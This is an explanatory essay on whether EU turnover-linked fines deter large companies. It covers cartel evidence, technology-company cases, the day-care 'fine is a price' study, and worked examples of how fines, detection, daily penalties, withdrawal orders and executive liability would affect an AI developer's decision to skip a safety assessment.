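The AI Act's fines have no track record yet, but the EU has capped fines for breaking competition law at 10 per cent of a company's annual turnover since 1962. Three newer laws also base their caps on turnover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows fines of up to 4 per cent for misusing personal data. The Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content, allows up to 6 per cent. The Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and business customers, allows up to 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for a repeated violation.

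The best evidence on deterrence comes from cartels. It suggests that higher fines restrain companies somewhat but still leave many cartels profitable. For technology companies, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases.

### Fines imposed on technology companies

Between May 2004 and August 2024, the European Commission imposed more than €42 billion in competition fines, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). The table covers some leading technology cases under all four laws. The maximums and shares use each company's reported revenue for the year before the decision, converted to euros at average exchange rates.

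| Case | Fine | Maximum | Share of turnover | From start of conduct to decision | In court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition law** | | | | | |
| Google, shopping search, 2017 | €2.42bn | €8.2bn | 3.0% | 9 years | Upheld, 2024 |
| Google, Android, 2018 | €4.34bn | €9.8bn | 4.4% | 7 years | Cut to €4.125bn in 2022, upheld 2026 |
| Google, AdSense, 2019 | €1.49bn | €11.6bn | 1.3% | 13 years | Annulled, 2024 |
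| Apple, music streaming, 2024 | €1.84bn | €36bn | 0.5% | Almost 10 years | Apple appealed |
| Google, advertising technology, 2025 | €2.95bn | €32bn | 0.9% | 11 years | Google appealed |
| **GDPR** | | | | | |
| Meta, data transfers to the US, 2023 | €1.2bn | €4.4bn | 1.1% | 3 years | Meta appealed |
| **Digital Markets Act** | | | | | |
| Apple, 2025 | €500m | €36bn | 0.14% | 1 year | Apple appealed |
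| Meta, 2025 | €200m | €15bn | 0.13% | 1 year | Meta appealed |
| Google, 2026 (two fines) | €890m | €36bn each | 0.25% | 2 years | Open to appeal |
| **Digital Services Act** | | | | | |
| X, 2025 | €120m | Not public | Not public | 2 years | X appealed |

Google's Android fine was the largest of these as a share of turnover, but was less than half the maximum. Google's fines since then have been much smaller relative to its revenue. Alphabet's revenue rose from $111 billion in 2017 to $403 billion in 2025, which automatically raised the maximum, but the Commission didn't raise the fines to match.

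X may be the exception. It doesn't publish accounts, but press estimates put its 2024 revenue at around $2.5 billion. If only X's own turnover counted, the maximum fine was about €140 million, and the Commission's €120 million fine came close to it. If the turnover of Elon Musk's other companies counted too, the maximum was much higher. The US government has joined X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. As of July 2026, the largest fine under the Digital Services Act was €550 million, imposed on the online marketplace AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*). That is roughly half a per cent of the revenue of its parent company, Alibaba.

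The competition cases took many years. Google's Android conduct began in 2011, and the Commission opened its investigation in April 2015, according to PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal*. The Commission issued its decision three years later, and Google then spent eight years in court before the final ruling on 2 July 2026, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) summarises. If a company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, paying a fine eight years after making the gain costs it less than half as much as paying immediately.

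Whether a fine is collected depends on the law it is imposed under. A company that appeals an EU competition fine has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The European Commission's factsheet *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021), whose text dates from 2011, reports that courts had upheld over 90 per cent of the fines' value. Data protection fines are harder to collect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, TikTok and many others because their European headquarters are in Ireland. By early 2026 it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, according to Irish press reports, because companies don't have to pay until the courts have dealt with their appeals.

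### How the Commission calculates a competition fine

The 10 per cent limit comes in near the end of the calculation, which starts from the company's sales in the affected market. For cartels the Commission adds a one-off "entry fee" of 15 to 25 per cent of a year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive. If S is annual European sales of the product, k the percentage for gravity (at most 30), n the number of years the violation lasted and e the entry fee, then

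basic amount = S × (k × n + e)

The Commission can raise this amount, for example for repeat offenders, or lower it for companies that played a small part. It then caps the total at 10 per cent of the whole group's worldwide turnover. If a company confesses to a cartel, the Commission reduces its fine after applying the cap, and the first company to come forward with enough evidence can pay nothing.

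*Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, 2021) reviewed how the Commission used this method up to mid-2020. For cartels, the Commission usually chose a gravity percentage of 15 to 17 per cent. The highest was 25 per cent, for a worldwide marine hose cartel whose members held 90 per cent of the market. In other competition cases, it chose between 2 and 11 per cent and rarely added an entry fee.

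Suppose a specialist firm and a conglomerate each sell €200 million of the same product a year and fix its price for five years. The conglomerate has been in a cartel before.

| | Specialist | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of sales × 5 years | €160m | €160m |
| Entry fee of 16% | €32m | €32m |
| 50% increase for the earlier cartel | – | €96m |
| 20% increase because the company is large | – | €58m |
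| Total before the cap | €192m | €346m |
| Worldwide turnover | €250m | €50bn |
| Cap | €25m | €5bn |
| **Fine** | **€25m** | **€346m** |
| Share of turnover | 10% | 0.7% |

The cap cuts the specialist's fine by €167 million and leaves the conglomerate's unchanged. A fine reaches the 10 per cent cap when the company depends heavily on the product in the cartel, whatever the company's size. Gentile and colleagues found that the cap had reduced the fines of 40 cartel members, but of no company in any other kind of competition case.

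The increase for size is the part of the method most like a day-fine. The Commission introduced it because a fine based on one product can be insignificant to a company that sells hundreds. But it usually multiplied the fine by only 1.1 or 1.2, and rarely by more than 1.4. Under a pure day-fine, someone with 200 times another's income would pay 200 times as much.

In Apple's music streaming case, the European Commission's ordinary method gave a fine of about €40 million, which the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, compared to a parking ticket for a company of Apple's size. The Commission added a lump sum of €1.8 billion for deterrence, making the fine about 46 times as large. Even so, the total was half a per cent of Apple's turnover.

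The guidelines also let the Commission raise a fine to exceed the company's illegal gain, where it can estimate that gain. Gentile and colleagues found no case in which it had done so. The Commission may have thought the ordinary calculation was enough, or wanted to avoid arguing in court about what a company would have earned by obeying the law.

### How many cartels get caught?

Researchers can't count undiscovered cartels, so Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If you mark and release 100 fish in a pond, and a tenth of your next catch has marks, the pond probably holds about 1,000 fish. Ormosi applied a more elaborate version to 492 companies the Commission caught in cartels between 1984 and 2005, looking at how often it caught the same ones again.

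Ormosi estimated that a cartel's chance of detection was below 20 per cent in most years and often below 10. This is an upper bound, since firms that have never been caught are probably better at hiding. He also cites two studies that instead estimated the chance from how long detected cartels had lasted. They found 13 to 17 per cent a year for the United States between 1961 and 1988, and about 13 per cent for the EU between 1969 and 2007.

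These figures are easy to misread because they are chances per year. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing* suggests that with a detection rate of 15 per cent, fines must be 6.7 times as large as they would be if detection were certain, in line with the H / p formula. But a cartel that runs for eight years with a 15 per cent chance of detection each year has a 73 per cent chance of being caught at some point. Since EU fines cover every year of the violation, the multiplier should then be closer to 1.4. The true multiplier is higher by an unknown amount, because some cartels are never caught.

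Of the 492 companies, 94 (19 per cent) had been caught more than once. Fines clearly failed to deter some of them. The Commission doubled one fine for the chemical company Akzo Nobel because earlier penalties in several industries hadn't changed its behaviour. Other repeat offences may not show a failure of deterrence, because large companies have more divisions that could each join a cartel, and some of the offences may have begun before the first fine.

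Ormosi's other estimate is more encouraging. In the year after the Commission caught a company, that company had only a 29 per cent chance of remaining among those the Commission might catch again, compared with 88 per cent in other years. So about seven in ten of the companies caught stopped fixing prices, learned to hide it better or went out of business, but the method can't distinguish between these outcomes.

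### Is price-fixing still profitable?

To compare fines with gains, researchers need to know how much cartels raise prices. In *Cartel Overcharges and the Deterrent Effect of EU Competition Law*, Smuda (2014) collected 191 estimates for Europe and found a median overcharge of about 18 per cent of the selling price. The cartels lasted just over eight years on average. A much larger database by the economist John Connor gives a median of 25 per cent of the price under competition, according to the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2024). That is 20 per cent of the price customers paid. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni corrected such estimates for bias and got a median of 16 per cent, or about 14 per cent of the price paid.

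Suppose a cartel member has sales of €100 million a year for eight years. If the gravity percentage and the entry fee are both set at 16 per cent of annual sales, the fine before any cap or reduction is €128 million for the eight years plus a €16 million entry fee, or €144 million in total.

| Overcharge, as share of price paid | Gain over eight years | Chance of paying the fine needed to make collusion unprofitable |
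|---|---|---|
| 14% (Boyer and Kotchoni) | €110m | 77% |
| 18% (Smuda) | €147m | Over 100% |
| 20% (Connor) | €160m | Over 100% |

At the two higher overcharges, the fine is smaller than the gain, so price-fixing is profitable even if the Commission always catches the company. At the lowest overcharge, a 73 per cent chance of detection is almost enough to deter it. The calculation ignores sales lost to the higher price, which would reduce the gain, and customers' compensation claims, which would add to the penalty. Fines below the gain can therefore still deter price-fixing when combined with lawsuits.

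Most of the detailed studies suggest that the fines were too low to deter cartels. In an earlier version of his paper, Smuda (2012) found that the illegal gain exceeded the expected punishment in 67 per cent of cases, even when he assumed the highest fines and detection rates. Combe and Monnier, in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, examined 64 Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009 and called the fines moderate compared with the illegal gains, whatever the chance of detection. Many of these cases predate the stricter 2006 guidelines.

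*Are Cartel Fines Optimal* reaches the opposite conclusion, that most of the recent fines it studied were large enough to deter. It takes into account that each cartel member is tempted to undercut the others and take their customers, so the cartel survives only while staying in is more attractive. A fine can make undercutting the better choice without taking away everything the cartel has earned. This is a good point about cartels, but it doesn't apply to a violation that one company commits alone.

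Fines also track the illegal gain poorly. A 2008 study by Yuliya Bolotova and John Connor found that cartels with larger affected sales paid larger penalties on average, but those with larger overcharges paid smaller ones. Bolotova and Connor think leniency and plea deals partly explain this, since the worst cartels may have the most to confess. The median total penalty, including compensation, was 4.9 per cent of affected sales, compared with a median overcharge of 27 per cent.

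### Separating the law from the fines

A ban can change behaviour even if the fines are small, because it lets customers sue, lets courts order companies to stop, and embarrasses managers. To show that fines matter, researchers need a case where the fines changed and the ban stayed the same.

The European Commission changed its guidelines for cartel fines in 2006, after concluding that the old method produced fines that were too low for large companies, long cartels and repeat offenders. Under the previous guidelines, each additional year of a cartel added 10 per cent to the starting amount of the fine. Since 2006 it has added 100 per cent, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2006).

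*An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) uses Connor's data on about 1,300 cartels from 1990 to 2017 to compare how overcharges changed in the EU and elsewhere. It finds that the 2006 guidelines seem to have reduced overcharges by the cartels that still formed in the EU.

This is probably the best evidence that larger fines restrain big companies, but it has weaknesses. The Commission revised its leniency rules in the same year, so the risk of a partner confessing may have changed along with the fine. The data also cover only detected cartels. If higher fines made the greediest cartels hide more carefully, the average overcharge in the data would fall even if the true average didn't.

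In later work with Joseph Harrington and others, Ormosi tested enforcement as a whole by comparing illegal cartels with historical ones that were legal. If enforcement works, cartels that would gain only a little shouldn't form, because the gain isn't worth the risk, and those that would gain a lot should either not form or hold their prices down to avoid attention. Illegal cartels should then have fewer very low and very high overcharges than legal ones, and the researchers found this pattern. Enforcement therefore has some deterrent effect, but the comparison can't separate the effects of fines, leniency and lawsuits.

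### How investors react

Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta (2013) found in *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* that a company's share price fell by about 3 per cent when the Commission raided its offices, and by about another 3.6 per cent after an unfavourable decision. The fine accounted for less than a tenth of the total loss. They think most of the rest came from investors expecting lower profits once the illegal conduct stopped.

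If so, having to obey the law hurt shareholders most. They lost that money because the company got caught, but a company that never broke the law wouldn't have had the profits from breaking it either, so the fall in value doesn't mean that breaking the law was a mistake.

Reputation can also matter. Haucap and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Franco Mariuzzo and colleagues of 339 listed companies that the Commission prosecuted between 1992 and 2015. Fines and damage to reputation acted as substitutes, so a fine had more effect on companies whose reputation didn't suffer. A fine might therefore add little deterrence for an AI developer that sells to cautious banks and hospitals, and more for one whose customers don't care how it tests its models.

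### What data protection law changed

The GDPR changed how companies handle data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud computing provider and found that two years after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, EU companies stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, in the week after the law took effect.

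The first large GDPR fine, €50 million for Google in France, came in January 2019, so the immediate drop in vendors can't have been a response to actual fines. It could have been a response to the threat of a 4 per cent fine, to the new duties themselves or to legal advice about both.

By the end of 2018, the websites were using as many vendors as they had before cutting back in May. One explanation is that they cut back because they feared large fines, then relaxed when none arrived. Another is that they found legal ways to return to the same vendors, such as adding consent banners. The first explanation would be more likely if companies had cut back again in countries where a regulator then imposed a large fine.

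The sequence of events is clearer in a French case over cookies, the files that websites use to track visitors. In January 2022 France's data protection authority announced a €150 million fine for Google because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. It gave the company three months to fix this or pay €100,000 a day. That April, Google announced a "Reject all" button and began introducing it in Europe. The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which took in €100,000 in under half a minute. The size of the penalty therefore can't have been Google's main reason for changing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Google may have expected larger fines if it refused, or had little to gain by fighting a direct order over a button.

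### Two readings of the record

Critics can point to fines of half a per cent of turnover, decisions made a decade after the conduct began, and billions in fines that Irish authorities haven't collected. Their best example is Google. In 2017 the Commission fined it for placing its own shopping service above competitors' in search results. In July 2026 the Commission fined it €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search, and €430 million for restricting app developers, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The 2026 search fine was imposed under a different law from the 2017 fine, but for much the same practice.

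The number of Google's fines is weaker evidence against deterrence. The conduct in the Android and AdSense cases began years before Google's first fine in 2017, so the fine couldn't have prevented it from starting.

Defenders of turnover-linked fines can point to companies that changed their products. In August 2024, 105 days after the Commission opened a case, TikTok permanently withdrew from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, and it paid no fine. Apple revised its App Store terms in June 2025, at the end of the 60 days it had to comply with the Digital Markets Act decision. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reports that Google is likely to avoid further fines because of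 its progress. Google says its changes to search have greatly reduced bookings and tourism revenue, according to Rao's *Google is facing a $1 billion fine* (2026). The company has an interest in exaggerating this, but if it is even partly true, Google is giving up something valuable.

Companies also spend a lot on compliance, though not always because of turnover-linked fines. Meta said in January 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme since 2019. That programme grew out of a settlement with American regulators, which included a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order and did not involve the EU's turnover percentages. The spending shows that a large penalty combined with close supervision can lead a company to invest in compliance.

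Both readings can be right, because the critics' evidence is mostly about whether companies break the rules in the first place, while the defenders' is mostly about what companies do after a regulator has singled them out. By then the company knows it has been caught, so p is close to 1, and the penalty for refusing to comply can be far larger than the original fine. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can charge Google up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The maximum is about €49 million a day, so eighteen days at that rate would cost almost as much as both July fines together.

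More cases of this kind are coming. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act through addictive design, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. In November it told TikTok to change its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the two companies comply, their compliance will be further evidence for the second stage but little evidence about the first.

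### Evidence that would distinguish them

To find out whether fines prevent first violations, researchers would have to measure violations without relying on regulators to find them. For cookies, a program can do this by visiting thousands of websites and recording which ones track people who refused. Suppose 40 per cent of news sites track these people in each of France and Spain, and the French authority then imposes a record fine on one French publisher. If the share fell to 25 per cent among other French sites and stayed at 40 per cent in Spain, the fine probably deterred companies that hadn't been fined.

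To isolate the effect of the fine's size, the same comparison would need two groups that face the same rules and the same chance of detection but different penalties. A legal threshold can create such groups. The AI Act's lower maximum fines for small firms might eventually allow this test, if enough firms fall just above and just below the size threshold and don't stay small to avoid the higher fines.

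There are too few very large companies for statistical analysis, so their internal documents would help. A memo showing that managers cancelled a feature after lawyers estimated the maximum fine would be good evidence of deterrence, and one showing that managers dismissed the fine and went ahead would be good evidence against it. Court cases sometimes reveal such documents, but mostly from companies that went ahead, because a company that cancelled its plans has committed no violation to be sued over.

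### How far this applies to AI developers

Platform violations are usually easy to see. Competitors could check whether Google placed its own hotel service at the top of the page, and they had good reason to complain. Outsiders can't see when an AI company skips a safety test or weakens a safeguard, so in this respect AI violations are more like cartels. But a cartel member can avoid a fine by confessing before the others do, and the Commission had granted full immunity in 52 cartels by mid-2020. An AI developer that skips a test has no accomplice to report it, so regulators would have to rely on employees, inspections and the company's own reports.

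Compliance with duties to publish documents and report incidents is easier to check, because regulators can look for missing or misleading documents. The closest precedent is the fine on X for transparency failures. That decision came a little over two years after the duties began, which is quick by the standards of competition law, but a developer might replace an AI model several times in that period.

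The low percentages in Google's cases may also be a poor guide to fines for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on AI for nearly all of their revenue and so resemble the specialist in the cartel example. In competition cases other than cartels, a gravity percentage of 5 is within the Commission's usual range. If the Commission applied that percentage to one year's sales of a model, the fine would already exceed the AI Act's 3 per cent ceiling for a company that sold nothing else, while Google's fine would be far below the ceiling. The Commission doesn't have to use this method for AI, but if it does, the ceiling will limit fines for the specialised developers first.

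The largest gap in the precedents is the lack of evidence about rare disasters. A cartel overcharges customers every day, so economists can measure whether it charges less after fines rise. Suppose ten AI developers each ignore a safety rule for five years, which gives each one a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There is still a 60 per cent chance that no catastrophe happens. A regulator that saw five years without one might conclude that its fines were working, even though every company was breaking the rule.

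## When does a fine become a licence fee, and what prevents it?

A fine becomes a licence fee when an AI developer pays it and goes on breaking the same safety rule, in effect buying permission. Even a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars can become a licence fee if the developer earns more than that from the violation.

### Prices and sanctions

In his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions", Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, defined a price as money the state charges for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. The Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a set of reviews from 1985, summarises his account of how the two affect behaviour, in which a price rises gradually as people do more of something, while a sanction jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden.

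Suppose a factory pays $10 for each tonne of a pollutant it emits. It will emit the 101st tonne, like the 100th, if doing so is worth more than $10. Now suppose the law instead forbids emitting more than 100 tonnes, and the penalty is $50,000. Almost every factory stops at 100. Raising the penalty to $60,000 would reduce emissions little, because few factories were close to finding $50,000 worth paying, but lowering the limit to 90 tonnes would reduce them a lot.

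Cooter recommended prices where officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions where they know what people should do but can't measure the harm. A required safety assessment fits the second description, because a regulator can check whether a developer did the assessment but can hardly say how much harm came from skipping it.

People have to know about a jump in fines for it to deter them. Finland's speeding fines jump at 20 km/h over the limit, but drivers didn't slow down to stay below that threshold, apparently because many didn't know about it.

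Under Cooter's test for telling prices from sanctions, a price depends on the harm and ignores the offender's state of mind, while a sanction is usually higher for deliberate violations. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching page based on his article, adds that sanctions rise with repetition. On that basis it treats parking fines as prices and drunk-driving penalties as sanctions. Huddinge's parking charges depend only on the type of offence, so they would count as prices too. Among the AI laws, New York's RAISE Act triples its maximum penalty for later violations, and the EU can fine a model provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, so both look like sanctions. California's SB 53 mentions only the severity of the violation, which is closer to a price.

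But calling a payment a sanction doesn't make offenders treat it as one. If the sanction is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, a company that cares only about money will treat it as a price.

### The day-care study

A small fine can also make people feel freer to break a rule than they did when there was no fine. In the best-known evidence, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children.

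For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
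|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and don't choose between them. One is that parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, and felt guilty about abusing it. Once lateness had a price, they felt entitled to buy as much of it as they liked, even after the price fell to zero.

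The other explanation is that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was 10 shekels. Before that, they might have feared that the centre would expel their child, because the contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late. Removing the fine didn't bring that fear back, because by then they knew that the manager was lenient.

A company's legal department probably feels less guilt than a parent facing a tired teacher, but the second explanation could easily apply to it. A developer that doesn't know how a state would respond to a skipped assessment may fear lawsuits, a ban or a hostile new law. If a statute caps the fine at $1 million, the developer has much less to fear, at least if it expects no other consequences.

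### Does the result generalise?

The day-care fine was less than a babysitter's hourly wage of 15 to 20 shekels, and teachers noticed every late parent. Gneezy and Rustichini expect a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Their study therefore gives little reason to think a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars would backfire.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein also criticised the data. In remarks that Econlib quotes, he complains that nobody checked whether the research assistants' records were accurate and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, including getting the managers' permission for him to call them. Lateness rose again, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families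 who had often been late before.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. When researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual and returned to their earlier answers once the fine was gone, though people may not behave as they say they would. *Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which participants could take money and some faced a penalty for it. A payment in advance reduced the amount taken, while an equally large payment afterwards had no clear overall effect. Some participants took more when there was a penalty and others stopped completely, so an average can hide both reactions.

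The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine tried a fine much closer to a day-fine. From January 2013, its 32 after-school centres charged parents for each quarter of an hour they were late, from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell by 40 per cent, from about 159 a month to 96.

The estimate for the year before comes from only 11 of the centres, and there was no comparison group. Among those 11, lateness rose in three. The town had also spent a year consulting parents and explained the fine as a matter of respect for the staff's time, so the fall can't be credited to income scaling alone. Deschamps and Pénin also stress that the town could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late. It never did so, but it also never specified how many times was too many, so parents couldn't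 assume that a few euros was the worst they faced.

### Releasing a model two months early

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion must complete a safety assessment before releasing a new model. Skipping the assessment brings the release forward by two months and adds $200 million to its profit. There is a 20 per cent chance that the regulator finds out and imposes a fine, which the company pays four years later.

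If the company earns a return of r per year on its money and pays after t years, the violation is profitable when

g > p × F / (1 + r)ᵗ

With a return of 10 per cent, (1 + r)ᵗ is 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, so each dollar of fine costs the developer 68 cents in today's money. The last column shows how likely the fine must be to make the violation unprofitable.

| Fine | Amount | Expected cost today | Average profit from the violation | Break-even probability |
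|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $1 million | $0.14 million | $199.9 million | None |
| 3% of turnover | $300 million | $41 million | $159 million | 98% |
| Twice the gain | $400 million | $55 million | $145 million | 73% |
| Eight times the gain | $1.6 billion | $219 million | −$19 million | 18% |

The fixed fine would not deter the company even if the regulator caught every violation. The turnover-linked fine is 300 times as large but still works as a licence fee, because to deter the company, the regulator would have to catch it 98 per cent of the time. Linking the fine to the gain isn't enough by itself either. The fine must be a high enough multiple of the gain to make up for missed violations and the delay, which here means more than $1.46 billion, or nearly 15 per cent of turnover.

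The table assumes that the regulator always imposes the full 3 per cent. If it imposed half a per cent, as in some of the EU's technology cases, the fine would be $50 million and wouldn't deter the developer even if detection were certain.

A company with a turnover of $100 billion and the same $200 million gain would face a fine of $3 billion. The expected cost today would be about $410 million, more than the gain, so the company would do the assessment. Below a turnover of about $49 billion, the 3 per cent fine is a licence fee for this violation. A fast-growing developer could cross that threshold after skipping the assessment but before the regulator decides.

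*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for India's data protection law and gets a more encouraging result. In its example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a penalised breach could cost it 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in reputational damage. If the chance of a penalised breach is 15 per cent, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, so complying is much cheaper. Complying remains cheaper as long as that chance is above about 2.9 per cent, so the book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

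That conclusion holds only if the developer gains no more than the cost of complying. If the developer above saved only the $2 million cost of an assessment, a 3 per cent fine would deter it even if the chance of being fined were only about 1 per cent. When the gain is a head start over competitors, the fine can also be too small. Damage to the developer's reputation would add to the deterrent, but it would have to lose almost $1.2 billion in business, valued at the time of the decision, to make up the shortfall.

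### Getting caught sooner and more often

Several other tools can change this calculation. The table shows which of them the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 contain.

| Tool | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to find violations | Incident reports, document requests, model evaluations, complaint and whistleblower channels | Incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Daily penalties | Yes, but no set rate for general-purpose models | No |
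| Higher maximum for repeat violations | No | No |
| Taking away the gain | A factor in fines for AI systems | No |
| Orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | No |
| Penalties for executives personally | No | No |

Better detection raises p, and faster decisions lower the break-even probability. If the developer paid the 3 per cent fine after one year instead of four, that probability would fall from 98 to 73 per cent.

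An outside auditor would quickly notice that a required assessment was missing. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's AI Office can evaluate models even before release. An inspection at that stage could stop the developer from getting its head start.

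Incident reports help only if companies file them. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The same article describes three ways for others to inform the AI Office: anyone can complain about violations that the office alone handles, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially.

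Employees are probably the best source of evidence that a developer skipped an assessment, since the safety team knows whether it happened. If 30 people know and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 45 per cent. Real colleagues' decisions aren't independent, because they have the same managers and hold shares in the same company. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

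Outside researchers can find dangerous behaviour in a model that is already on sale, but the company might sue them or close their accounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports legal safe harbours to protect them.

### Penalties that grow

A daily penalty targets a company that keeps breaking the rule after the regulator has caught it. For the developer above, the EU's maximum daily penalty for AI systems would add up to about $41 million a month. No company would pay that for long to avoid a $2 million assessment. But the penalty starts only after the regulator intervenes, so the developer keeps whatever it gained from releasing early.

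The Schatz–Warner bill in the US Senate also uses daily penalties, set at $250,000 a day. Mills reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The board could matter more than the penalties if it found violations that nobody now looks for.

Higher fines for repeat violations stop a company from treating each fine as a routine cost, but an AI developer may commit many violations before it pays the first fine. A developer that releases a model every six months and skips the assessment each time would commit eight violations in the four years before it pays for the first. Whether the other seven count as repeat violations depends on whether the law requires an earlier ruling or just an earlier violation. RAISE's maximum for later violations is only $3 million, so the distinction would hardly matter in this example.

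### Taking back the gain

Disgorgement means taking away an offender's gain. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, explains that perfect disgorgement leaves the offender exactly as well off as if it had obeyed, and so indifferent between obeying and violating. To deter a deliberate violation, the penalty has to be more than the gain.

If the developer has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and repayment is delayed by four years, having to return the $200 million would cost it only $27 million on average. Disgorgement is more useful alongside a fine than on its own, because it takes more from a developer whose violation was unusually profitable.

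Some gains are easier to take away directly than through a fine. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition algorithms. The settlement required the company to delete those algorithms as well as the photos it had improperly kept. Deleting a frontier model could cost a developer far more than a fine, though the developer would keep what its staff had learned from building it.

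An order to withdraw a model takes away time on the market, which is what the developer gained by skipping the assessment. If skipping it gains two months and the regulator catches half of these violations within weeks, a suspension of just over four months makes skipping unprofitable, and nobody has to estimate the gain in dollars. The order also stops the danger during the assessment, which a fine doesn't do.

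Italy has shown how quickly a withdrawal order can work. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. But a withdrawal order can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it hurts customers who depend on the model. A regulator may therefore hesitate to use it against the largest developers, whose models thousands of businesses rely on.

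### Making executives pay

The person who decides to skip an assessment may get a bonus for the early release and leave before the company is fined. Personal liability lets a regulator penalise that person too, even after they leave. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can penalise senior managers in finance who break its conduct rules. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous whistleblowing letter.

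The authority's fines for individuals start from a percentage of their income, up to 40 per cent in the most serious cases, and it forbids employers from paying them. The reasoning behind day-fines does apply here, because a person pays the fine.

One drawback is that responsibility in a large company is hard to trace, and a firm may appoint someone to take the blame. British financial regulators address this by making firms record in advance which senior manager is responsible for what. Good people might also refuse to run a safety team if one mistake could cost them 40 per cent of their income.

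### When the harm is larger than the company

None of these financial penalties can make a company pay more than it has. The judgment-proof developer in the earlier example had $200 million in assets and could spend $5 million on a precaution that would eliminate a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident.

Cooter's 1999 paper contains a method for harms that money can't compensate, such as a child's death. The court starts from the precaution that society expects and sets liability just high enough to make it worth taking:

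L = B / p

where B is the cost of the precaution and p is how much it reduces the chance of an accident. For the developer, that is $5 million ÷ 0.01, or $500 million. This is a twentieth of the harm, but still two and a half times what the company owns.

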